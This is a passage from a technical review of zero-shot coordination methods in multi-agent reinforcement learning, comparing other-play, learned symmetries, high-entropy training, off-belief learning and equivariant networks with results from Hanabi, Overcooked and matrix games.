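| Other-play with learned relabelings | 27.81 | 15.80 | 12.01 |

Cross-play more than doubles, to 15.80, but this is still less than a tenth of what training partners can score together. The gap between self-play and cross-play also shrinks, with about 94% of the reduction coming from the collapse in self-play and only 6% from better cross-play. *Expected Return Symmetries* emphasizes the smaller gap, but cross-play is the better measure of success here, because two cooks who never moved would have no gap either.

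Some loss in self-play is expected when agents give up fast private signals for slower methods that strangers can follow, as Alice does when she shows Bob the animal instead of signalling. But agents that made this trade should do nearly as well with strangers as with their own partners, and the Overcooked agents score 43% lower in cross-play than in self-play.

The relabelings may also be faulty. An inaccurate relabeling gives an agent a partner that misreads the kitchen during training, and the best response to such a partner may be to do very little. The cross-play objective has no penalty to keep its maps one-to-one, which makes inaccurate relabelings more likely. In Hanabi, the researchers confirmed that relabeled policies still played well. A similar measurement in Overcooked would show whether the drop in self-play comes from avoiding conventions or from bad relabelings.

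Later work on OvercookedV2 suggests a simpler remedy for some of these failures. Benintendi and colleagues used a different kitchen, Demo Cook Simple, in which only one cook sees the recipe. In Gessler and colleagues' original tests, other-play that relabeled the two ingredients scored 47 in cross-play. Benintendi and colleagues raised this to 116.8, mainly by centring each cook's view on the cook instead of using a fixed map of the kitchen. With the fixed map, agents had also formed conventions about particular positions, which relabeling the ingredients could not remove.

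This supports the case for discovering relabelings, since people had listed the ingredients but missed the positions. But it also shows that changing what agents see can remove a convention so that no one has to discover it. The two experiments used different kitchens, so their scores are not comparable, and Benintendi and colleagues did not test learned relabelings. No independent team seems to have repeated the Hanabi or Overcooked discovery experiments.

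## Can training avoid arbitrary choices without discovering any symmetry?

In the three-action matrix game, an agent can learn to take the safe action 3 without discovering that actions 1 and 2 are interchangeable. Two training methods aim for this kind of result without needing a list of symmetries. One makes agents act more randomly while they learn. The other, off-belief learning, changes what agents assume about their partners' past actions.

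### Why more randomness can lead to a single policy

Forkel and colleagues prove that if the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, the weight of the bonus for acting randomly, is large enough, an idealized form of training ends at the same policy wherever it starts. In their setting, each agent has a table with one number, called a logit, for every action after every local history. The softmax formula turns the logits $\theta$ into probabilities:

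$$\pi^i_\theta(a^i \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp(\theta^i(a^i \mid \tau^i))}{\sum_{b^i} \exp(\theta^i(b^i \mid \tau^i))}$$

Training moves the logits in the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla\, \mathrm{Ent}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the idealized version, called gradient flow, the program calculates this direction exactly and takes infinitely small steps. There is then a finite threshold $\alpha'$. For any coefficient above it, the flow reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, and that policy is equivariant under every environment symmetry. Agents from separate runs would be identical, so their cross-play return would equal their self-play return.

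The proof has four main steps:

1. Training can stop only at a Boltzmann policy with temperature $\alpha$, because the direction is zero only when each logit equals the action's value divided by $\alpha$, plus a constant.
2. If the bonus were all that mattered, the only stopping point would be the policy that makes every action equally likely. For a large but finite $\alpha$, exactly one stopping point lies near that policy, and the flow moves towards it from anywhere nearby.
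3. Rewards are limited in size, so action values are too. With a large enough $\alpha$, the bonus outweighs them whenever the logits are far apart, and the flow always ends up near the uniform policy.
4. A symmetry only rearranges the logits, and it rearranges the direction of training in the same way. It therefore turns any stopping point into another stopping point. As there is only one, the symmetry must leave it unchanged.

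The last step works without anyone knowing the symmetries. The theorem does not cover real training, however, which takes finite steps based on noisy estimates. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to such training, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part in an erratum after finding a mistake in the proof. They still conjecture that the extension is true. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, which large games require.

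A policy above the threshold may be so random that it plays badly, so after training the agents always take their most probable action, a step called greedification. Since actions with higher values have higher logits, this is the action that works best with a partner as random as the one in training. If several actions tie exactly, the agent chooses among them at random, which keeps the policy equivariant.

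### Two small games

In experiments on the matrix game, Forkel and colleagues found that the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Solving the Boltzmann equations gives a value of about 1.10. The table gives the solutions below and above this value.

| Entropy coefficient | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | After greedification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, one run | 48% | 11% | 41% | Action 1 |
| 1.0, another run | 11% | 48% | 41% | Action 2 |
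| 1.2, every run | 28% | 28% | 44% | Action 3 |

At a coefficient of 1.2, a partner is equally likely to take action 1 or action 2, so the payoffs of 2 and −2 cancel. Taking action 1 then earns 0.44 on average, while action 3 always earns 1. The random policies return only 0.69, but greedification raises this to 1, the best that strangers can do. Action 3 becomes the most probable action at a coefficient of about 1.04, slightly before the probabilities of the other two actions become equal. Agents can therefore be compatible after greedification even if their underlying policies still break the symmetry a little.

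The method also works in the game where Alice can signal an animal to Bob, provided that showing him the animal reduces the reward by 3. With coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5, Alice learned to show the animal and Bob learned to decline to guess after a signal, for a reward of 7. With coefficients from 7.5 to 7.9, Alice already preferred to show the animal, but Bob still attached an arbitrary meaning to the signals.

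If showing the animal costs 8, it is still the best choice for strangers, since it earns 2 and ending the game earns 1. But when the coefficient is above the threshold, Alice learns to end the game. According to the Boltzmann equations, the threshold is about 8.0 whatever the cost of showing the animal. At that coefficient, Bob correctly names a visible animal only 71% of the time, so his response is worth 6.8 on average instead of 10, which is more than a cost of 3 but less than a cost of 8. Bob is reliable enough to justify a cost of 8 only when the coefficient is below about 4, and at those values the runs form incompatible conventions again.

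Forkel and colleagues give a second example of failure, in which two players earn 3 if they both take action 1 or both take action 2. They earn 2 if they both take action 3, and nothing otherwise. Action 3 is the best choice for strangers. With a highly random partner, however, actions 1 and 2 are each worth about 1, and action 3 only about 0.67. After greedification, each player therefore chooses between actions 1 and 2 with equal probability, for an average return of 1.5 instead of 2. This policy respects the symmetry between actions 1 and 2 but never uses action 3, the only action that the symmetry leaves unchanged.

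This game also shows a practical risk of greedification. A trained network almost never gives two actions exactly the same probability, so a tiny accidental difference determines which one the agent always takes. Agents from separate training runs can then choose different actions, even though their policies were nearly identical before greedification.

### Why the form of the bonus matters

A closely related method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds the entropy to the return, so an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where it can act randomly. In the method covered by the theorem, the bonus affects how randomly the agent acts in a situation, but not whether it tries to reach it. The two methods are the same in a game with one round but can differ in longer games.

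Forkel and colleagues show the difference by adding a second round to the matrix game. The players reach it only if they earn a reward of 2 in the first round, and each then chooses among ten actions that all give no reward. If they always match on action 1 in the first round, they always reach the second, where choosing at random gives them a combined entropy of $2 \log 10 \approx 4.6$. If they also play the first round at random, they have an entropy of $2 \log 3 \approx 2.2$ in that round but reach the second only two times in nine, for an average total of about 3.2.

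Maximum-entropy training therefore rewards the players for agreeing on action 1 or action 2, and a higher coefficient strengthens this incentive. Two incompatible policies remain no matter how high the coefficient is. IPPO, the algorithm used in the experiments below, has the kind of bonus that the theorem covers.

### Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents on Hanabi with three kinds of network: a standard network with memory, a network without memory, and a public-private network, which keeps a memory only of what all players can see and processes the partners' cards separately. The table gives average scores after greedification for the two networks with memory. The higher coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

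| Players | Coefficient 0.01, self-play and cross-play | Higher coefficient, self-play and cross-play | Higher coefficient, public-private network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 and 15.45 | 24.48 and 24.45 | 24.49 and 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 and 3.57 | 24.48 and 24.28 | 24.66 and 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 and 0.31 | 24.34 and 24.10 | 24.55 and 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 and 0.32 | 23.32 and 21.27 | 23.73 and 23.59 |

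With the low coefficient, cross-play scores collapse as the number of players grows, because each seat holds an agent from a different run and a single incompatible convention can ruin the game. The higher coefficient almost eliminates this problem and lowers self-play scores very little, except with five players.

Designers do not have to agree on an exact coefficient, because two-player agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible as long as both values were high and fairly close together. Each designer can also look for a suitable value alone by training several agents at each setting and raising the coefficient until self-play and cross-play scores match. But the right range depends on the network. Agents without memory needed much higher coefficients than agents with memory.

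It also depends on a setting called $\lambda$, which controls how training estimates whether an action did better than expected. With a low $\lambda$, the estimate depends mainly on the critic, a network trained to predict future rewards, while with a high $\lambda$ it depends more on the rewards that actually followed. A critic that happens to favour one label can pass this bias on to the policy. The table shows two-player cross-play scores for different combinations.

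| $\lambda$ | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.05 | Coefficient 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.58 | 7.94 | 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 14.36 | 16.18 | 24.32 |
| 0.9 | 22.78 | 24.48 | 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 22.59 | 24.23 | 14.99 |
| 1.0 | 23.14 | 14.96 | 10.07 |

The three lowest scores in the bottom right come from agents that scored just as badly with their own partners, so they were compatible but had not learned to play well. A coefficient of 0.05 therefore works well in this training setup, but not necessarily in others.

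### Overcooked, Yokai and other tests

Overcooked tolerates far more randomness. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play after greedification could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, while the earlier Overcooked studies they cite used at most 0.1. Gessler and colleagues traced most Overcooked failures to situations that agents had never met in training. A more random training partner leads an agent into more of them, so the benefit of randomness may have little to do with labels.

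In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that agents could no longer learn to play effectively. Closing the gap seems to require more randomness than coordination allows, as it does when Alice has to pay 8 to show Bob the animal. Some extra randomness may still help when combined with known symmetries. When Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents for Yokai, a coefficient of 0.05 gave better self-play results than 0.01 with all three network types they tried.

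Benintendi and colleagues tested high-entropy IPPO in three other environments. In their five-card matching game, cross-play stayed at chance level for every coefficient they tried, up to 100,000. This is expected because the cards are interchangeable and the IPPO agents cannot see what their partner is pointing at. More surprisingly, the gap between self-play and cross-play remained after greedification. Near-ties are a likely cause, because an agent that always picks its most probable card turns a negligible preference into a fixed choice.

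Their second test was Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents on a grid must collect apples together. High entropy improved both self-play and cross-play but left a small gap between them. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe, the best entropy coefficient gave a cross-play score of 125.3, compared with 104.2 for ordinary IPPO and 116.8 for other-play with the ingredient symmetry. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Cross-play matched self-play only at coefficients that made self-play much worse.

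### Did entropy beat discovery?

In two-player Hanabi, high-entropy agents scored 24.45 in cross-play, compared with 21.64 for agents that learned their own relabelings. The high-entropy agents also needed much less training, at 10 billion steps each, while an agent in *Expected Return Symmetries* used 144 billion steps just for its final search for relabelings.

The two papers disagree about how badly ordinary training does, however. The cross-play score of 15.45 at a coefficient of 0.01 is far above the 4.02 of the IPPO baseline in *Expected Return Symmetries*. Several differences in the setup could have contributed:

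- **Randomness and network.** *Expected Return Symmetries* does not report the entropy coefficient or the network for its baseline. A coefficient well below 0.01 or a network without memory could explain a low score.
- **Training settings.** It lists a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95, while the other paper used 0.999 and 0.9. It also lists a learning rate fifty times lower, although that figure may apply only to the search for relabelings.
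- **Selection.** Each of its five agents was the best of five runs by self-play score. Forkel and colleagues used four runs without selecting among them.

The difference in $\lambda$ is an unlikely explanation, since agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95 scored 22.59 in the table above. Selection could matter more, because the runs that do best with their own partners may have the most elaborate private conventions. But the selected agents averaged 24.04 in self-play, less than the 24.51 of the unselected ones, so the training probably differed too.

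Chance may account for much of the rest. Forkel and colleagues trained two sets of four agents with a coefficient of 0.01, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 and apparently the same settings otherwise. One set scored 15.45 in cross-play and the other 22.78. Differences this large can easily arise if most pairs either understand each other or fail completely. Four agents form six pairs. If success scored 24 and failure 0, the average would be 24 if all four agents shared a convention, 12 if one differed (three pairs succeed), and 8 if they split two and two (two pairs succeed).

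The baseline in *Expected Return Symmetries* fits this pattern: its median cross-play score is 0.12, although its average is 4.02. The usual error estimates do not reflect this problem because they treat pairs that share an agent as independent. The high-entropy score is much more trustworthy in this respect, since two separate sets of agents scored 24.45 and 24.48.

High entropy is therefore the better method for two-player Hanabi, although nobody seems to have compared the two approaches with the same code and settings. Known or learned symmetries could still be more useful where the entropy threshold is too high. In the version of the animal game where showing the animal reduces the reward by 8, other-play with the right symmetry still leads Alice to show it, because Bob doesn't have to act randomly during training.

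### Can the symmetries be read off the policy?

High-entropy training does not produce a list of symmetries, but its policy contains evidence about them. If $\phi$ is an environment symmetry, the policy above the threshold satisfies

$$\pi^i(\phi(a^i) \mid \phi(\tau^i)) = \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i).$$

When the relabeling leaves the history unchanged, so that $\phi(\tau^i) = \tau^i$, the two actions must have equal probability. In the matrix game, actions 1 and 2 each have a probability of 28% at a coefficient of 1.2. When Alice sees a cat, she must be equally likely to signal "on" and "off", because swapping the signals does not change what she has seen.

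In Hanabi, swapping two colours usually changes the history. If a partner holds a playable red card and a useless blue one, hinting red should be more likely than hinting blue, even though the colours are interchangeable. The symmetry only requires the probabilities to swap when the colours of all the cards swap too. To check this, an agent needs a candidate relabeling of the observations, and finding one is the hard part of the search.

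Two actions can also have equal probabilities without being interchangeable, as long as they are equally valuable with a particular partner. Suppose action 3 in the matrix game paid 0 instead of 1. All three actions would then be worth 0 on average with a partner who chooses uniformly at random. A high enough coefficient would therefore give each a probability of one third, but swapping actions 1 and 3 would still change the payoffs.

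Unequal probabilities are more informative. If two actions clearly differ in probability after some history, no symmetry that preserves that history can exchange them. An agent could use this to rule out candidate symmetries before running a search that takes more compute.

Above the threshold, all runs produce the same policy, so comparing runs, as the QED algorithm does, would no longer help find symmetries. The identity relabeling already matches the runs' policies perfectly. The agent would instead have to look for relabelings that leave this policy unchanged, and then test them against the rules or returns.

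### Off-belief learning

Conventions depend on what agents infer from each other's actions. Bob guesses "cat" when the light is on because he expects Alice to turn it on for cats, and Alice does so because she expects Bob to guess "cat". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) breaks this circle by having each agent interpret past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while still expecting everyone to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. In the simplest case, $\pi_0$ chooses every action at random.

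Let $B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ be the probability that the full history is $\tau$, given what agent $i$ has seen and assuming that everyone has followed $\pi_0$. The value of a situation is then

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid \tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right].$$

Off-belief learning calculates action values in the same way and turns them into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. In a game where players take turns, this gives exactly one policy for each choice of $\pi_0$ and temperature. The last player's beliefs depend only on $\pi_0$, so the values of the last actions are fixed. This in turn fixes the values of the actions before them, and so on back to the start.

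Hu and colleagues tested this in a version of the animal game where showing the animal costs 5 and Bob earns 0.5 for declining to guess. If Bob assumes that Alice signals at random, he learns nothing from a light, so he declines. If he sees the animal, he can name it regardless of what he believes about Alice. She therefore earns 0.5 by signalling, 1 by ending the game and 5 by showing the animal, and she learned to show it in all ten training runs. If she instead trained with a partner who stays random, she would learn to end the game.

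Agents that reason in words can make the same mistake as self-play agents. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave this version of the game to language models from different companies. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, but GPT-5.2 interpreted it as dog, and each model described its choice as natural. When given a shared set of written principles for coordination, the models consistently showed the animal and earned 5, without anyone listing the game's symmetries.

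In Hanabi, off-belief learning with a random $\pi_0$ produces agents that rely on what hints literally reveal. These agents averaged 20.85 in cross-play and knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. Repeating the procedure with the new policy as $\pi_0$ lets agents infer more from each other's actions, in a way that separate runs can reproduce. After four rounds, cross-play reached 23.76. Forkel and colleagues later reached 24.30 with six rounds of their own version, slightly below the score for high-entropy training. Each of their off-belief runs took more than 240 hours on one processor, compared with more than 40 for a high-entropy run.

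Off-belief agents also did better than other-play agents when paired with an imitation of human players, averaging 16.76 points after four rounds, compared with 8.55. Forkel and colleagues paired their high-entropy agents only with one another, so it is unclear whether they would do as well with people.

### What off-belief learning needs

Off-belief learning does not need the symmetries, but it does need a simulator that can start from any sampled situation. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first train a belief model to predict a player's hidden cards from that player's history. They train it on games played by $\pi_0$, where the training program can see those cards. When training the agent, they draw a possible hand from this model, place it in a simulated copy of the game, and let the partner respond to the agent's action with its current policy. They use the result to evaluate the action.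 An agent learning only from its own experience would not have such a simulator.

The method also relies on players taking turns. If two players earn 1 for choosing the same lever at the same moment and 0 otherwise, there are no past actions to reinterpret. Off-belief learning is then the same as self-play, and separate runs can settle on different levers. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the choices in order and hiding the first one until the second player has moved. The second player assumes the first chose at random. This works well in the three-action matrix game, since action 3 is the best response to a random player and the first player can expect the second to choose it.

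With interchangeable levers, this training method removes the convention without giving the players another way to coordinate. The second player finds every lever equally good and chooses at random, so the first player has no reason to prefer a lever either. *Expected Return Symmetries* notes that the same happens in the two-round game with three levers. The players ignore the choices they saw in the first round, so they match with probability 1/3 in each round, for an average of 2/3 of a match over the two rounds.

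High-entropy training has the same weakness in this game. Against a random partner, every lever is equally good in both rounds, so choosing at random is a Boltzmann policy at every temperature, and above the threshold temperature it is the only one. Other-play with the six lever permutations averages 4/3 matches over the two rounds, because it rules out preferences for particular levers but still lets the players use what happened in the first round.

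## How does a policy network use symmetries once they are known or learned?

Other-play changes what an agent encounters in training to encourage it to treat interchangeable labels alike, but the trained agent may still favour some labels. Designers can instead build a policy network that cannot favour any, either by constraining the weights of every layer or by averaging an unconstrained network's outputs over all the relabelings in a symmetry group.

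### Constraining the weights

A basic network layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$. A relabeling $\phi$ rearranges the inputs through a matrix $L_\phi$ and the outputs through a matrix $K_\phi$. The layer is equivariant if rearranging its inputs has the same effect as rearranging its outputs:

$$K_\phi W = W L_\phi \quad \text{for every } \phi \in \Phi.$$

Suppose a layer receives one number for each action in the three-action matrix game and returns one number for each action. Swapping actions 1 and 2 must make no difference, so the weights must have the form

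$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & c \\ b & a & c \\ d & d & e \end{pmatrix}.$$

This leaves five free weights instead of nine. The layer treats actions 1 and 2 alike whatever values training gives those weights. If every layer meets its own constraint, and the functions between layers act on each number separately, the whole network also meets its constraint.

Researchers used to solve these equations by hand for each new group. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, automated the work with an operation they called a symmetrizer:

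$$S(W) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} K_\phi^{-1} W L_\phi$$

Symmetrizing turns any matrix into one that meets the constraint. In the example, it replaces the two diagonal weights for actions 1 and 2 with their average, and does the same for the other matching pairs. The program symmetrizes many random matrices, extracts a minimal set from which it can build all the allowed matrices, and then learns how much of each to use.

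Van der Pol and colleagues tested this on three single-agent tasks: balancing a pole, catching prey on a grid, and playing the video game Pong. The equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones in all three. In Pong they also learned faster than networks trained on reflected copies of the data, a method that is the single-agent counterpart of other-play. The advantage was much smaller in Breakout, another video game.

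### Averaging the outputs

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, extended the symmetrizer from one layer to a whole network. Let $f(\tau)$ be the list of numbers, one per action, that the network returns after history $\tau$. The symmetrized network is

$$S(f)(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} \phi^{-1} f(\phi(\tau)).$$

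For each relabeling, the program renames the history, runs the network, and changes the actions back to their original names. It then averages the results. To check that this is equivariant, rename the history with some member $\psi$ of the group and write $\chi$ for $\psi$ followed by $\phi$. Then $\phi^{-1} = \psi\chi^{-1}$, so

$$S(f)(\psi(\tau)) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} \phi^{-1} f(\phi\psi(\tau)) = \psi\left[\frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\chi \in \Phi} \chi^{-1} f(\chi(\tau))\right] = \psi\big(S(f)(\tau)\big).$$

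The middle step holds because $\chi$ takes each value in the group exactly once as $\phi$ runs through the group. Averaging leaves an already equivariant network unchanged, since all the terms in its average are equal.

In the matrix game there is no history to rename, and the group contains only the identity and the swap. Averaging turns the policy $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$ into

$$\left(\frac{p_1 + p_2}{2},\ \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2},\ p_3\right),$$

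which gives actions 1 and 2 equal probability, as equivariance requires. But "always take action 1" becomes $(½, ½, 0)$, a coin toss between the two risky actions, and strangers still earn 0 on average.

Averaging during training gives a better result. If both players use the same averaged policy and take a risky action with total probability $x$, their return is $1 - x^2$. Training then pushes $x$ towards 0, so both players end up taking the safe action 3.

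Averaging action values instead of probabilities also helps. An agent whose partner always takes action 1 learns the values 2, −2 and 1 for its three actions. Averaging over the swap of actions 1 and 2 changes these to 0, 0 and 1, so the agent picks action 3 without further training. The new values are what each action would earn with a partner whose labels had been shuffled. The method relies on good value estimates for actions the agent has stopped taking. In longer games, the estimates are also still calculated as if the old convention applied from the next step on.

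### Memory and the Hanabi results

Agents in Hanabi need memory, which usually comes from a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer that passes two lists of numbers, the hidden state and the cell state, from one step to the next. Muglich and colleagues run the network on every relabeled version of the new observation, starting each run from the same memory, and average the resulting memories as well as the outputs. In their tests, averaging the memories did slightly better than keeping only the memory produced under the original labels.

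Muglich and colleagues state that the network is equivariant however it handles memory. This is true if the memory stays fixed while the labels change, but a memory kept under the original labels depends on how earlier colours were named. Averaged memory avoids this problem, but it cannot record whether two hints at different times named the same colour, because relabeling any single observation leaves it unchanged. This probably matters less in Hanabi, where each new observation usually shows agents what past hints revealed about each card. Keeping a separate memory for each relabeling would preserve the lost information and make the proof hold for whole histories.

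Averaging over all 120 colour permutations would take 120 runs of the network per decision. Muglich and colleagues used two smaller groups instead. One contains the five cyclic shifts of the colours, and the other adds five reflections of the cycle. They applied both groups to agents that were already trained. The table gives average cross-play scores.

| Original training | No averaging | 5 relabelings | 10 relabelings |
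|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The method needs no retraining, so its 3-point gain for independent Q-learning is impressive. With off-belief learning, it set a record at the time, but the gain was only 0.12 points, with a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10. High-entropy training has since done better without using any symmetries.

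The other-play agents had trained with all 120 permutations. If that had made them fully equivariant, they should not have improved, so their gain suggests that they still favoured some colours.

Muglich and colleagues also trained new agents with other-play over one of the smaller groups and then averaged over the same group. These agents scored 15.45 with five relabelings and 16.08 with ten. The original other-play agents scored 15.32 with a standard error of 0.65, so these results are weak evidence that a few relabelings work better than 120. Muglich and colleagues warn that average cross-play scores can vary greatly between sets of agents when settings or random seeds change.

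The Simplified Action Decoder agents remained poor partners, and 82% of their games ended with a score of zero, down from 87%. Muglich and colleagues point out that averaging can fail when a policy behaves very differently under each relabeling. The average of many unrelated sets of action probabilities is close to uniform, so the agent plays almost at random.

### What if the list is incomplete?

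The proof fails if the relabelings do not form a group. An example is the policy $(1, 0, 0)$ over three interchangeable actions when the only listed relabelings are the identity and a cyclic shift that turns action 1 into 2, 2 into 3, and 3 into 1.

| Step | Policy |
|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0) |
| Average over the identity and one shift | (½, ½, 0) |
| Apply the shift to that average | (0, ½, ½) |
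| Average over the identity, one shift and two shifts | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

The shift changes the first average, so the policy it gives is not equivariant. Including the double shift completes the group, and the shift no longer changes the resulting average.

*Expected Return Symmetries* averages Hanabi policies over 11 learned relabelings and states that the result is invariant under them. Each relabeling swaps two actions, but doing two different swaps in a row never gives another single swap, so the list isn't closed under composition and averaging over it doesn't guarantee invariance. If the 11 swaps are all different, combining them in every possible way produces at least 240 rearrangements of the actions. The learned observation maps are also inexact, which adds error.

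*Expected Return Symmetries* reports how this averaging affected median cross-play scores in its three Hanabi populations.

| Training | No averaging | Averaged over the known colour symmetries | Averaged over the learned relabelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Other-play with known symmetries | 8.14 | 8.70 | 9.91 |
| Other-play with learned relabelings | 22.03 | 22.50 | 22.25 |

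Averaging changes the self-play scores by only 0.02 in either direction, less than the reported uncertainty of 0.03, so these scores do not support the paper's conclusion that averaging improves coordination in every population. The paper also states that the learned relabelings help the self-play agents more and the known symmetries help the other two populations more, but the table shows this only for the agents trained with learned relabelings.

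One possible reason self-play did not improve is that the paper averages action probabilities. Muglich and colleagues symmetrized Q-learning agents, whose networks estimate action values. As the matrix game shows, averaging probabilities can turn a convention into a random choice where averaging values would select the safe action. However, the two sets of agents also differed in many other ways.

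An incomplete list can still bring a policy close to symmetry if it is a random sample from the group. For any one policy, averaging over $n$ relabelings drawn independently and uniformly reduces the expected squared departure from symmetry to $1/n$ of its original size. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove a stronger result that covers every function in a class at once. To reduce the squared departure, averaged over the group, to a fraction $\varepsilon$, it is enough to use about

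$$\frac{8}{3} \cdot \frac{\ln |\Phi|}{\varepsilon}$$

well-chosen relabelings, whereas exact symmetry can require all $|\Phi|$. For the 331,776 symmetries of Bullard and colleagues' 17-message game, about 340 relabelings would reduce the departure to a tenth. For the 120 colour permutations of Hanabi, the formula gives 128, more than the whole group, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger groups.

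A search finds some kinds of relabeling more easily than others, so a learned list is a biased sample of the symmetries. In Yokai, a list could contain every colour permutation but no quarter-turn of the grid, and averaging over it would not affect conventions about positions. Wrong entries can do more harm than missing ones, because they mix in actions meant for a different situation. The robots that averaged over poorly learned rotations did worse than robots that used no symmetry.

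### Networks that learn how much to share

Another option is to let training decide which weights should be equal. Van der Linden, García-Castellanos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Symmetries via Weight-Sharing with Doubly Stochastic Tensors*, do this with soft permutations. An ordinary permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else. A soft one can contain fractions, as long as every row and column still adds up to 1. For two items,

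$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

is a mixture of 90% "leave them alone" and 10% "swap them". To produce such matrices, the program starts with any table of positive numbers and repeatedly rescales its rows and columns. Each layer applies several soft permutations to one set of basic weights, and training adjusts the permutations and the weights together. Nothing forces the permutations to form a group.

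The researchers compared this network with an ordinary image network and with one that has quarter-turn symmetry built in. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly. Each column uses the better of two learned versions.

| Network | Rotated digits | Digits of varying size | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 99.3 | 78.8 |
| Built-in quarter-turns | 99.0 | 97.5 | 76.7 |
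| Learned sharing | 98.0 | 99.3 | 78.8 |

Built-in symmetry improves performance when it fits the images but reduces it otherwise. Learned sharing avoids this reduction on resized digits, though it does not beat the ordinary network on rotated ones. On photographs, it matched an ordinary network with about three times as many parameters. For the rotated digits, the learned permutations closely resembled quarter-turns. But the resources required grow with the square of the group size, and the permutations in later layers were sometimes nearly identical.

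In *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking*, Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026) start with a network that treats all its inputs as interchangeable, and add an input that marks the differences that matter. In the matrix game, this input could mark actions 1 and 2 as A and action 3 as B. Swapping actions 1 and 2 leaves the marks unchanged, so the network must treat those actions alike, but it can treat action 3 differently. Changing the marks changes the symmetry group without changing the network. For more complicated groups, the method marks pairs of items, which sometimes allows a few unwanted relabelings.

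This network can also find a missing symmetry. In one task, it received two lists and had to identify which items in each list also appeared in the other. The order within each list doesn't matter, and neither does the order of the two lists. Goel and colleagues built in only the reorderings within lists. During training, the weights for the two lists became nearly the same, so the network had learned that the lists could be exchanged. The method can fail when the built-in symmetry group is much larger than the true one, because training cannot separate weights that the design ties together. In a task of estimating body positions from images, requiring the network to treat left and right alike raised the error from 34.7 to 39.5.

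Several other methods adjust equivariance during training. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns from the data how far each layer should depart from equivariance. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) loosens the constraint early in training and restores it by the end, so the finished network is exactly equivariant. A designer can also penalize a network when relabeled inputs fail to produce relabeled outputs. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) uses such a penalty for mirror images, and notes that the penalty makes networks only approximately equivariant.

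Self-play is still unsafe with these methods, because a self-play pair in the matrix game gains by treating equivalent inputs differently, whereas an image recognition network does not. A network free to choose its own weight sharing in self-play would therefore learn to break the symmetry that agents need to coordinate with strangers. To learn the right sharing, it would need a training signal that penalises conventions, such as other-play or cross-play with separately trained agents.

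### When agents have to differ

Equivariance also prevents an agent from singling out one of several interchangeable options unless something in its history distinguishes that option. The same restriction applies to the agents themselves when they are interchangeable. Teams often consist of identical agents that run copies of one policy, which makes training more efficient but can stop them from taking different roles.

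The XOR game is the simplest example. Two players each choose action 0 or action 1, and they earn 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. If both use the same policy, see the same thing and choose action 0 with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$. A deterministic policy has $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, so it always fails. They do best when each tosses a fair coin, which succeeds half the time.

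Memory helps if the game has several rounds. The players can toss coins until their choices differ and then repeat those choices. Their first success takes two rounds on average, and after that they never fail. They still need randomness at the start, because identical deterministic players with identical observations would also have identical memories.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, break the tie within a single round. Their method has three steps:

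1. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team.
2. Each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers when its network combines information about the team. The agent with the highest number therefore ignores all its teammates, and the one with the lowest number ignores none.
3. All the agents run the same network, but they now process different information and can choose different actions.

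Exact ties have probability zero. The policy still treats agents equally, since swapping two agents along with their numbers swaps their actions. The table gives success rates in the XOR game and in a version where three players must choose three different actions. "Greedy" means agents take their most probable action, and "sampled" means they choose actions at random according to their probabilities.

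| Method | 2 players, greedy | 2 players, sampled | 3 players, greedy | 3 players, sampled |
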